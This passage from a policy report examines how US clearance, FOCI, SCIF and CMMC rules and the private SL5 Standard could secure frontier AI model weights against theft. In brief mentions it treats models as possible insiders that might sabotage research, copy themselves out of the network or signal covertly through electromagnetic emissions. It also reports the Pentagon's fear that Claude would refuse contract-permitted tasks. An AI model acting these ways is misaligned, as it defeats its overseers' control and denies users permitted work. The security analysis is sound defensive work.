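Most of the waiting is for personal clearances. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives DCSA's figures of 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret, which cover the fastest 90 percent of industry cases in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. ClearanceJobs later reported a Top Secret average of 243 days, but DCSA had started counting all cases by then, so the higher figure isn't evidence that clearances now take longer. A company whose managers have never held clearances must wait for them to be cleared before it can get a final facility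 clearance, though DCSA may grant an interim one.

The clearance lets the company's staff see classified information, but DCSA must separately approve any place where the company stores it and any computer that processes it. About 40 percent of cleared facilities don't need this approval because they hold nothing classified on site. Their employees do the classified work at a government site or another contractor's.

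### Foreign owners and their votes

Suppose a Norwegian shipping group owns part of the sonar company. The company must disclose this on a standard form, and DCSA decides whether it amounts to foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). DCSA considers the size of the stake, any foreign government involvement, that country's record of spying on the United States, and the sensitivity of the information. According to the eCFR, a company found to be under FOCI is ineligible for a facility clearance until it has effective security measures in place.

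The usual measures depend on how much power the foreign owner has.

| Foreign owner's position | Instrument | What changes | Effect on access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few shares to elect a director | Board resolution | The board identifies the owner and certifies every year that it can be kept away from secrets | No special limit |
| A board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director | No limit |
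| Effective control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a voice on the board but cannot have a majority | The most sensitive categories may need a separate finding that access serves the national interest |
| Effective control, with the owner giving up its votes | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens approved by the government vote the foreign shares and join the board | No limit |

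Under a proxy agreement, the owner keeps the profits while the proxy holders run the business independently. The agreement can reserve a few decisions for the owner, such as a merger or a bankruptcy filing. Under every instrument except the board resolution, the company must set up a permanent board committee on security, and DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year. A company may have to separate its email and networks from its foreign parent's, and it generally can't share an address with the parent.

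Foreign influence can come through debt or revenue as well as share ownership. A company that owes money to a foreign bank or earns most of its income abroad may have to repay the loan or find other customers before DCSA is satisfied.

The process is slow when ownership changes. Industry representatives told GAO that getting a change approved through DCSA's computer system could take a year, and that the system accepted only one change at a time. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026), the program's advisory committee heard a request that March to extend the current 30-day deadline for reporting changes in foreign ownership or influence.

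### Duties after the clearance

The sonar company must now collect and combine information that could reveal an insider threat. It must report actual, probable or possible espionage to the FBI, and tell DCSA about suspicious approaches to cleared employees. It must also report adverse information about those employees, but not rumors. Courts have held that an employer may not be liable for defamation over reports the rules require. AI developers would need the same protection if a law made them report on their engineers.

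If the company suspects it has lost a secret, it must start an inquiry immediately. Its final report must include the name of anyone primarily responsible and any discipline imposed. The company also inspects itself every year, and its senior management official certifies the result to DCSA.

A company that finds a rule impractical can ask for a waiver. It must propose an alternative measure and say how long the waiver should last, and it can't use the waiver until the government approves it. The Pantex weapons plant had a similar rule for its workarounds.

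DCSA reviews each facility's security, usually with notice, and can examine any area or container under the company's control. Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. If the company falls short, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which stops it from winning new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the customer agrees. If the company can't or won't protect secrets, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must return or dispose of all classified material.

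### Damage instead of an attacker

None of these rules specifies how strong an attacker the sonar company must withstand. Classification levels are based on the harm that disclosure could do. Officials mark information Confidential if disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave." The level determines who may see the information and how the company must store and transmit it.

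The rules are still clearly aimed at foreign intelligence services. They require contractors to report any contact suggesting that such a service is targeting an employee, and they count a country's espionage record against its investors. But the standard for a safe that holds Secret documents doesn't change with the number or strength of the countries that want them. DCSA partly compensates for this when it chooses which facilities to review. It scores facilities on 17 risk indicators, and its guidance prioritizes those with technologies that foreign adversaries are targeting.

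The government also keeps most of the intelligence. In 2023, DCSA identified and reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to obtain classified information and technology from industry. One company may see a single odd message from a recruiter, while DCSA can see that the same recruiter has written to ten other companies. The rules require a company's senior official to make decisions using classified threat reports, but the government decides what those reports contain. This arrangement is sensible because no contractor could assemble the wider picture, but it leaves contractors unable to judge whether the prescribed safeguards are good enough.

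An AI regulator could keep the labels and add a description of the likely attacker. A model whose theft would do exceptionally grave damage could be required to withstand attackers at OC4 or OC5 on RAND's scale. The developer would then know both how much the model matters and how capable its likely attackers are.

### Too few reviewers

DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and 5,500 classified computer systems in industry. It completed 4,634 security reviews in fiscal 2025, up from 2,775 in 2022, when the pandemic was still limiting visits. At that rate, the average facility gets a review about every two years and eight months.

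DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late. In 2023, DCSA reported that it had the resources to properly oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry. It asked for more staff, recommending an option that included 230 more of the representatives who conduct reviews. By September 2025, the Pentagon office above DCSA had adopted none of the options, and officials there said the request lacked supporting data. They were instead considering less frequent reviews and giving more of the work to the military services.

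DCSA has also tried to save effort by assigning about 5,000 facilities that hold no classified material to a national center, which had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors in June 2025. GAO held 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, and participants in all 12 criticized the center.

The reviews do find problems. DCSA had 815 security violations open at some point in fiscal 2025, mostly involving classified information ending up on an unclassified system, and it closed about 70 percent of them by September 2025. It also counted 1,032 open vulnerabilities, of which 42 percent involved faulty procedures and missing training and 11 percent involved computer security. These figures don't measure how many secrets spies took, because contractors mostly report their own violations and can't report thefts that skilled spies hide from them.

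The best-known leak involving a cleared contractor happened on a government network. Edward Snowden worked for Booz Allen Hamilton at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii when he left for Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. He held a Top Secret clearance, his employer had a facility clearance, and his job gave him legitimate access to the agency's systems. Contractor staff at a government site follow the host's security procedures, so even a perfect review of Booz Allen's own offices would not have stopped him. The agency needed controls on what trusted users could copy, and an AI developer needs them too, however carefully the government vets its engineers.

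Booz Allen dismissed Snowden and kept its government business. Revoking a large contractor's clearance would interrupt work the government wants done, so revocation is hard to use against the companies that matter most. A government that relied on two or three AI developers would have the same difficulty.

### Reaching model weights through a contract

The program covers classified information that the government discloses to a contractor or that a contractor develops for the government. A developer that trains a model with its own money, on unclassified data, for ordinary customers falls outside the program. The government could bring the model's weights under security rules by contracting for them, classifying them or passing a new law.

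Contracts are the quickest route, because the government can use them under existing law. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified work, and OpenAI and xAI reached agreements in February 2026 to supply theirs. A customer that large can ask for cleared staff and tighter controls.

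A government contract may protect only the copy of a model that the government uses. On a classified network, cleared administrators and monitored connections protect that copy, mainly because of the secret data it processes. The same weights, or nearly the same, may also run in a commercial data center that serves the public, with whatever protection the developer chose. A foreign intelligence service would go after the commercial copy. To prevent this weakness, the contract would have to set security terms for every copy the developer holds, including those the government never uses.

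Developers can also decline government contracts. Mitch and colleagues point out that rules based on federal purchasing apply only to companies that want the government's business, and that very strict terms could drive some of them away. The rules might then not cover the developer with the weakest security.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fell out over the terms for military use of Anthropic's model, Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes the company's account, in which the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, then insisted that September that the model be available for "all lawful uses." Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and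 lethal autonomous warfare. Talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, also began in September and ended without agreement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision*.

The dispute became public in February 2026. On March 4, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent notices designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Defense contractors could no longer use Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

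The courts have split over the two designations. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one, finding that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under the statute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

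Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

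The two sides were arguing about what Claude would do for the military, not about how well Anthropic guarded it. The designation removed Claude from defense work, but its weights were still just as useful to a thief. If a developer's security duties came only from its defense contracts, a dispute like this one could end those duties along with the contracts. DCSA can also terminate a facility clearance once a company no longer needs access to secrets, and the reviews and classified threat reports would then stop too.

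The government needs to be able to drop a supplier whose product it considers unreliable, and a developer needs to be able to refuse work it objects to. Both are easier to accept if the developer's duty to protect its model weights does not depend on a government contract.

### Classifying weights that the government did not make

Classified information stays secret after a contract ends, but weights that a company trains for itself don't clearly qualify for classification. Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. A president could rewrite the order to cover these weights, but the developer would probably sue, and the government might owe it compensation.

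Congress has let the government impose secrecy on private work before. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order inventors to keep a patent application secret even when the government has no stake in the invention. But this power applies only once someone files a patent application, so it doesn't cover model weights, which developers don't patent.

The Atomic Energy Act goes much further. Since 1946, it has restricted data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and on producing the material for them, except for data the government has released. The definition doesn't depend on who created the data, so the Department of Energy applies it to private work done without government money. In 2001, the department used this authority to classify parts of a laser process for enriching uranium that Silex, an Australian company, had been developing. Companies remained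 interested in the process after the restriction. The department can also issue permits that give companies access to restricted nuclear data for civilian purposes, even if they have no government contract.

A similar law for AI could restrict the weights of any model above a set level of dangerous capability from the moment they exist. It would cover every developer, including those that refuse government work, as well as anyone who received a stolen copy.

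Its constitutional basis is uncertain. In 1979, a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, which the author had written without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it. Model weights may be easier to restrict than an article, since few people publish them to express an idea, but some developers release them for others to study and build on.

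Timing is a more practical problem. A physicist designing a bomb knows from the start that the work is restricted, but a developer may not know that a model is dangerous until after training. The law would then make the weights secret immediately, and some of the people who trained them could no longer work on them. Restricting large training runs in advance would avoid this, but it would have the usual drawback of a compute threshold.

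Commercial use is another obstacle to classifying model weights. When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act, the government ran nearly all nuclear work and there was no civilian market to disrupt. AI developers sell to the public, and their customers use the models over the internet. Regulators could perhaps classify the weights and leave the model's answers unclassified, but they would have to approve connecting a classified system to millions of unvetted users.

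Congress could instead impose security duties without making anything secret, as it did for chemical plants and pathogens. Mitch and colleagues judge that legislation would reach every high-risk developer and could set the highest standard of the approaches they compare, including protection against foreign states. It would also cost the industry the most. Legislation would also let the government protect model weights without bringing in the citizenship rule, which classification would require.

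### Foreign researchers and investors

At a hypothetical AI developer, 300 people can copy or alter the weights of its best model, and 120 of them are not US citizens. If the government classified the weights, those 120 could not get ordinary clearances, even if they were permanent residents.

The program has an exception called a limited access authorization. In rare circumstances, DCSA can grant one to a foreign national who has unique or unusual skills urgently needed for a particular government contract, if no suitable citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve it. It covers only information that the government is willing to release to the person's own country, and never Top Secret information.

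If officials classified the weights as Secret, the developer could make that case for each of its 120 foreign employees and would probably succeed for a few, mostly from close allies. If officials chose Top Secret, none of the 120 could continue the work. It is hard to see how they could choose a level lower than Top Secret for a model they believed could help someone build a biological weapon.

The 180 citizens would have to wait too. At 227 days for a Top Secret clearance, many would still be waiting when training ended, though DCSA can grant citizens temporary access in the meantime. The company could not clear a large reserve of staff in advance, because the rules limit requests to the minimum the work needs and forbid contractors to build up a "cache of cleared employees."

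The developer could reduce the damage by putting the finished weights in a separate subsidiary that employed only cleared citizens, while everyone else used the model through tools that prevent copying. That might work for a deployed model, but during training researchers need to inspect and change the model constantly, and going through the subsidiary would slow them down.

Even the program's definition of access, the ability and opportunity to "gain knowledge" of classified information, fits model weights badly. It makes sense for a document, but an engineer can copy a trillion numbers without learning anything from them. The pathogen rules describe the danger better because their test is whether someone could gain possession.

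The FOCI rules would be easier for the same developer to meet. If a foreign pension fund held a few percent of the shares and had no right to a board seat, the developer might need only a board resolution. If a foreign technology company held one seat, a security control agreement would probably be enough. Foreign data centers would raise harder questions, since a cleared facility must be in the United States or its territories. So would any foreign customer or lender important enough to influence the company. A developer that raised money every six months would also have new investors to report before DCSA had finished reviewing the previous ones.

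Officials could apply the FOCI review without classifying anything. A law could require each frontier AI developer to disclose its foreign owners, lenders and major customers, and let the government impose one of the instruments in the table. DCSA has already added headquarters staff, partly because Congress expanded its duty to vet companies. It is also developing software to assess foreign influence in defense contracts more generally.

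Companies without classified contracts can also receive threat intelligence. Under a program for critical infrastructure, the Department of Homeland Security may share classified information with people and organizations it selects. If the program included AI developers, a few cleared citizens on each security team could read about the spies targeting their company. The researchers would not need clearances, and access would not depend on the company keeping the Pentagon as a customer.

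## Secure rooms for intelligence: SCIF standards as a physical baseline for model weights

The government's most closely held reports on spies who target AI developers are often sensitive compartmented information (SCI). If the government shared one with cleared employees at a developer, they could not read it at their desks, because people may read, store or discuss SCI only in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. A SCIF can be one room in an office suite or a whole building, and the government specifies its construction down to the spacing of the screws in some walls. Officials wrote these specifications for papers, conversations and office computers, but security specialists have begun adapting them for model weights.

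### Who approves the room

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), known as Intelligence Community Directive 705, gives the head of each intelligence agency the power to accredit SCIFs. The agency head can delegate this power to one named person, the accrediting official. If a room will not meet the standards, the accrediting official must request a waiver, and the agency head or a different official decides whether to grant it. An agency also needs a waiver to build a room that exceeds the standards, presumably because agencies are supposed to accept each other's SCIFs, which would be harder if each added its own requirements.

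As with a facility clearance, a company needs a government sponsor before it can get a SCIF accredited. Adamo Security's *An overview of what's required for the construction of a SCIF*, a builder's guide, explains that sponsorship would probably come through a contract. A developer that wanted a SCIF only for its own model weights would have no sponsor, and the weights would not be SCI.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) describes what to build. The accrediting official and a site security manager first assess the threats to the site, its weaknesses and what it will hold. Before anyone awards a construction contract, the manager writes a construction security plan and the accrediting official approves it. The plan covers who may work on the site, how guards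 check them, and how the builder protects the drawings. Inside the United States, American companies should do the work, preferably with American citizens. These precautions matter because a spy on the building crew could hide a microphone in a wall before the facility holds any secrets.

For SCIFs abroad, the State Department rates how capable local adversaries are of technical spying, and the rating helps determine the construction rules. Americans do the finishing work, such as closing up the walls, and they need Secret clearances where the threat is low or medium and Top Secret clearances where it is higher. The ratings are classified, and the link between a rating and a particular city normally is too. The contractor therefore receives only a specification, while the government keeps the threat assessment behind it and checks the result.

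### Walls, alarms and phones

The main choice is between closed storage, where staff lock all SCI in government-approved safes when they leave, and open storage, where they may leave it out. Construction also depends on "security in depth," meaning an outer layer of protection likely to expose an intruder before he reaches the SCIF. A fenced compound with controlled gates qualifies, as does a building with its own alarms and access controls. Security in depth is mandatory abroad. Inside the United States, it allows a lighter wall and a slower response.

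| Use of the room in the United States | Suggested wall | Maximum response time |
|---|---|---|
| Closed storage | Wall A: three layers of ⅝-inch wallboard on studs, with sound-absorbing fill | 15 minutes |
| Open storage with security in depth | Wall A | 15 minutes |
| Open storage without it | Wall B, which adds steel mesh, or Wall C, which adds ½-inch plywood | 5 minutes |

None of these walls would hold off a determined team for long. For SCIFs abroad, the specifications refer builders to Walls B and C when a perimeter must resist forced entry for five minutes. That matches the response time for open storage without an outer layer, which implies an attacker who needs about five minutes to break in and whom guards can handle when they arrive. The specifications don't state the number of attackers or their weapons. A vault needs much stronger construction, such as eight inches of reinforced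 concrete.

Floors and ceilings must meet the same standards as the walls. Ducts with openings larger than 96 square inches generally need steel bars or a grille. Windows must not open, and those less than 18 feet above the ground need alarms and protection against forced entry.

Ordinary SCIF walls must meet Sound Group 3, which requires a sound transmission rating of at least 45. At that rating, someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but not understand it. Conference rooms with amplified sound must meet Sound Group 4, which requires a rating of at least 50. These ratings protect against accidental overhearing, while other measures are needed to stop a spy with listening equipment.

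The alarm must be on whenever the SCIF is empty. To test a motion sensor, someone takes four steps at one step per second, pauses, and repeats this around the room. The sensor must respond in at least three of every four trials. More than one false alarm in 30 days in any alarm zone requires a technical investigation. If the system fails, cleared staff must occupy the room or guards must watch the outside continuously until the alarm works again. A technician must start repairs within four hours of the call. At Y-12, easy stopgaps allowed repairs to wait for months, but the SCIF stopgaps are so inconvenient that the manager has a strong reason to get the alarm fixed.

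Visitors and staff generally leave their phones outside. The rules class multi-function cell phones as high-risk devices, and the accrediting official may admit them only for official business and with measures that reduce the risk to low. Cables should enter through one opening where possible. Staff must account for every cable and remove or ground unused wires. Cables carrying unencrypted SCI between SCIFs must run through a protected distribution system, such as hardened or alarmed conduit.

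Electronic equipment also gives off faint signals that a nearby spy may be able to use to reconstruct data. The government calls protection against this TEMPEST. A specialist reviews the plans and may recommend foil in the walls, treated windows, or a non-conducting break in a metal pipe that could carry signals outside.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to adapt these rules to model weights. SL5 is the top level on RAND's scale. The document is a private proposal with no legal force, and the version published in March 2026 is a preliminary draft. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as a project inside a nonprofit. Senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the acknowledgments, they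 do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026, online edition updated in June) adds instructions to an existing federal catalog of security controls. It contains 43 controls in 10 families. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff, so a developer that followed all 43 would still need many other controls to reach SL5.

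Thiergart and colleagues replace the government's part in the SCIF rules with private equivalents:

| | SCIF rules | SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| What the room protects | Sensitive compartmented information | The developer's most capable models and related secrets |
| Who accredits it | An intelligence agency's official | The developer's chief security officer or site security manager |
| Who may enter alone | People with government clearance and approval for SCI | Nobody; two people with the developer's top clearance, SenL-5, must be present |
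| Protected conduit between buildings | For unencrypted SCI | For all traffic from systems that hold the weights, even if encrypted |

SenL-5 is the highest of five private sensitivity levels. Candidates fill out a disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances, and investigators interview them and their references. The developer rescreens them every 13 months. Unlike the FBI, private investigators can use only sources lawfully open to companies. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that developers may need government help to vet people well enough to guard against attackers at this level.

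Self-accreditation is the weakest of these substitutions. A developer's chief security officer works for executives who may lose a product launch if a room isn't approved, a conflict that an intelligence agency's accrediting official doesn't face. The SCIF rules even bar the official who accredits a room from deciding on its waivers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Y-12's experience suggests that it often will not, since the contractors there assessed themselves and federal officials believed them. A government that adopted the standard should restore accreditation by its own officials.

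A SCIF-based standard for model weights could also keep the rule that agencies accept each other's SCIFs. A cloud provider could then have a data center accredited once for every developer that rents space there, instead of satisfying each customer's security chief separately.

### Enclaves inside a closed network

The standard divides buildings into Red Zones, which meet an applicable subset of the SCIF specifications, and Black Zones, which have no network connection to the protected information. All computers and terminals of the "SL5 Network" must be in Red Zones. The network has no connection to the internet, though it can link several sites through encrypted lines. Each line passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

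The weights sit in smaller "Weight Enclaves" within this network. Only systems that need direct access to the weights run there, including those that train the model, run it and study its internal workings. An enclave runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively inside it. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. Researchers, whether human or AI, run their experiments outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the wider network.

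Electromagnetic protection is also stricter than in an ordinary SCIF. Every Red Zone needs shielding against leaking signals, and enclave systems that process the protected models need shielded racks. The racks must reduce signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues worry about both foreign spies and the models themselves, since an advanced model might learn to communicate secretly by varying its computer's emissions.

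This arrangement makes sense for the kind of developer they have in mind, one close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get more and more of a model's value from internal use, so it could tolerate a network that no customer can reach. The arrangement suits today's business of selling access to models much less well.

### An office SCIF and a training data center

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) considers data centers for training frontier models a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place. They also differ physically from the offices that the SCIF rules were written for. The invented figures below compare a small office SCIF with one large data hall.

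| | Office SCIF | Data hall |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 40 by 50 feet (2,000 square feet) | 400 by 500 feet (200,000 square feet) |
| Outer wall | 180 feet | 1,800 feet |
| Electrical load | 20 kilowatts | 100 megawatts |
| Contractors and other visitors | One a week | 60 a day |
| AI chips | None | 100,000 |

**Size.** The hall has a hundred times the floor area but only ten times the length of wall. SCIF rules treat the ceiling as part of the perimeter, so the roof is a bigger problem than the walls. A light industrial roof would need reinforcement to resist forced entry, and might need much more to carry radio shielding.

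**Cooling and power.** Nearly all of the 100 megawatts turns into heat that must leave the building. Removing it with air warmed by 10 degrees Celsius would take about 8,300 cubic meters of air a second. At five meters a second, that air would need nearly 18,000 square feet of openings, all with bars or grilles. Water warmed by the same amount could carry the heat at 2.4 cubic meters a second. At two meters a second, it would need pipes with a combined cross-section of about 13 square feet. A developer that wants the option of a Red Zone should therefore cool with water. The specifications also call for electricity to enter a SCIF at a single point, but a data center operator wants separate supplies so that one fault can't stop a training run.

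**Alarms.** An office SCIF is empty at night, so the last person out can turn on the motion sensors. People work in the data hall around the clock, so the sensors would be useless in occupied areas, and the developer would depend more on door alarms and the rule that nobody works alone. A developer can encrypt a stored copy of the weights and keep the key elsewhere, which is roughly equivalent to locking papers in a safe. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so weights in use are more like papers left out on a desk.

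Contractors such as electricians, plumbers and chip technicians rarely have a developer's highest clearance, SenL-5, so the standard requires someone who does to escort them continuously. If one escort can watch three people, the hall's 60 daily visitors need 20 escorts at a time. SenL-5 is meant for the few people trusted as custodians of the weights, but this rule would push the company to give it to people whose job is to escort contractors. A separate clearance for escorts, with no access to the weights, would solve this.

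**Hardware.** If 5 percent of the chips fail each year, technicians will replace about 14 a day. A new chip could carry a hidden modification, and a failed one could still hold keys or data. The standard requires the developer to inspect critical hardware before first use, with methods such as X-rays, and to test a sample of chips before accepting them. This work would be quick for a few office computers but constant in the data hall. The developer should also destroy failed chips on site unless it can prove they hold nothing sensitive.

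**Links between sites.** Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Transfers above the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted drives. This would hurt a developer that trains one model across several data centers. If its sites exchanged updates every ten seconds, a daily courier would reduce 8,640 exchanges a day to one. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily exchanges by courier might work for some forms of training, and ask for better ideas.

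Researchers could not connect from home, because every terminal must be in a Red Zone. The developer could build Red Zone offices in other cities, but researchers would have to give up phones, wireless headsets and video calls there. The clearance rule is a bigger problem. Only SenL-5 holders may be in a Red Zone without an escort, so each of 300 researchers would need either the top clearance or an escort. The SCIF specifications offer a better model because they allow separate compartmented areas within one SCIF for viewing, discussing or storing particular secrets. A developer could similarly let most researchers into a terminal room but only a few people into the hall.

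Limiting outgoing data protects a model's weights only if its answers to customers are much smaller than the weights. At one megabyte a second, an enclave could send about 250,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes per token. That is enough to send 2,500 people 100 tokens a second each. Serving a million people at that speed would require 400 megabytes a second, and a thief who took over that connection could copy two terabytes of weights in about 83 minutes.

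A popular public service therefore can't run from an enclave with a tight limit. The developer would have to serve the public from a less protected copy, which is the same weakness that a government contract can leave, or spread users over many small enclaves, each with its own limit. The second option would multiply the construction and the number of copies to guard. RAND's highly secure inference data centers would not solve this, since RAND recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

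The standard is thus most practical for a model that the developer uses only internally. A new model could stay in an enclave during training and testing, when few outsiders need it.

### What a secure room can stop

A well-built SCIF protects against attackers who have to get close. It makes it harder to break in, plant a microphone, follow an employee through a door, photograph a screen or pick up signals from the street. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial chips generally don't design against physical attacks, so keeping AI chips in a SCIF provides some of the protection they lack.

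Walls don't stop a foreign hacker who enters through the network, hides malicious code in a software update or tampers with a chip at the factory. SCIF rules cover cables and some of the computers that run alarms, but agencies rely on other rules to secure the classified computers inside. The SL5 Standard addresses remote attacks with an isolated network, signed software and data limits. A developer that copied only the standard's construction rules would still have servers vulnerable to these attacks.

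Isolation has limits too, because the developer must still bring in training data, which an attacker may have tampered with. Under the standard, the developer holds all outside data in a separate area until automated tools have screened it, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that today's best detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

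Authorized insiders are the other large gap. In April 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance who had taken secrets out of a secure facility at a Massachusetts base and shared them with an online chat group. Walls and locks did not stop him because he was allowed to be there. An Air Force investigation found that some colleagues had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need and had failed to report it fully.

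The standard has stronger protections against insiders than a SCIF does. Two people must approve important operations on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. Even if both conspired, the limit on outgoing data would slow a theft over the network. But they could still steal the weights by walking out with the encrypted drives that the standard requires for large transfers, if they could also get the keys. The developer should therefore log and search everyone who carries storage media, and give the keys only to people who don't carry it.

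Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as possible insiders, because a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the network. Many of the same defenses would help, but the first version has no controls specifically for this danger.

### The case for building early

Thiergart and colleagues argue for starting soon because of the order in which the work has to happen. Chipmakers must design security features into a chip before they manufacture it, and these features take years to develop. Builders can put shielding in a wall far more easily before the servers arrive. The paper doesn't estimate what a Red Zone would cost or how long it would take to build. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. A developer is unlikely to convert an ordinary data hall that fast. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward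 Security Level 5* proposes a national program to reach the level.

Suppose security features would add $100 million to the cost of a new hall, while adding them to a finished hall would cost $400 million. Building them in from the start is cheaper on average if there is more than a 25 percent chance that the developer will need them. Time lost during a conversion would lower that threshold, because leaving a hall full of chips idle is expensive.

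Developers risk building to the wrong standard. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how much shielding the racks need, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and the government may choose different rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains the catalog of controls behind the SL5 Standard, has released a draft analysis of AI data center security, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

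The features worth building in now are water cooling, a roof strong enough to carry shielding, space for double-door entrances and a single route for cables. All four would be useful under almost any version of the rules and are hard to add later. Shielded racks can wait until the requirements are clearer.

The SCIF rules also offer a precedent for keeping a secure building in reserve. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICS 705-2* allows a SCIF that has lost its accreditation to regain it once under the original standards, after a review and inspection, if it has been under Secret-level control for less than a year. An AI regulator could inspect a data hall during construction, let the developer use it for ordinary work under basic access controls, and inspect it again before the developer moves in the most dangerous weights. The first inspection has to happen before the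 wallboard goes up, because afterward it is hard to see what the builders left inside the walls.

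## Defense contractors' networks: cybersecurity certification under CMMC

Much of what a foreign spy would want from a defense contractor is on its ordinary office network, in drawings, specifications and test results that the government hasn't classified but still wants protected. The government calls this controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors protect it.

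CMMC is mostly about stopping people from copying files over a network, which is close to the problem AI developers face. But in July 2026 the department suspended the program's main feature, certification by outside assessors.

### Nine contractors and their passwords

The duty to protect CUI is older than CMMC. A standard contract clause gave contractors until the end of 2017 to meet the security requirements in SP 800-171, a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company in effect promised to comply when it signed the contract, but the department rarely checked.

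Between March 2015 and June 2018, contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the department. NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by a defense trade association, explains that these reports prompted the Secretary of Defense to request an audit. The department's Inspector General selected 26 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, but auditors could evaluate the contracts of only nine.

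DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) found that contractors did not consistently take the required security measures. Some failed to enforce strong passwords or require a second proof of identity at login, and some had not fixed known weaknesses in their systems. Government contracting offices also did not verify that a company's network met the requirements before awarding a contract, and did not always mark CUI or tell the contractor which information was CUI.

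Nine companies are too few to show how common these faults were among tens of thousands of contractors. But all nine had a binding duty, and an outside check would have caught these basic faults. DoD OIG's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) later found security problems at academic and research contractors too.

The Department of Defense responded with an interim rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020). Contractors would score themselves against SP 800-171 and report the result, and CMMC would gradually add outside certification. To justify the rule, the department cited an estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. That estimate covers the whole economy, so it doesn't show how much certifying defense contractors would save.

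The first version of CMMC had five levels. The department cut them to three in 2021, published the final program rule in October 2024, and began the rollout on November 10, 2025, more than six years after the audit.

### Three levels, sorted by the government's data

CMMC sorts contractors by the information they hold. Level 1 applies to companies that hold federal contract information, which is nonpublic material provided by or produced for the government under a contract, such as a delivery schedule. Companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) fall under Level 2 or 3. The table follows the eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), which gives the rule as written before the 2026 suspension.

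| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15, from a general federal contract clause | The company, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Less sensitive CUI | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | The company, every three years |
| 2, certified | Most CUI | The same 110 | An accredited private firm, every three years |
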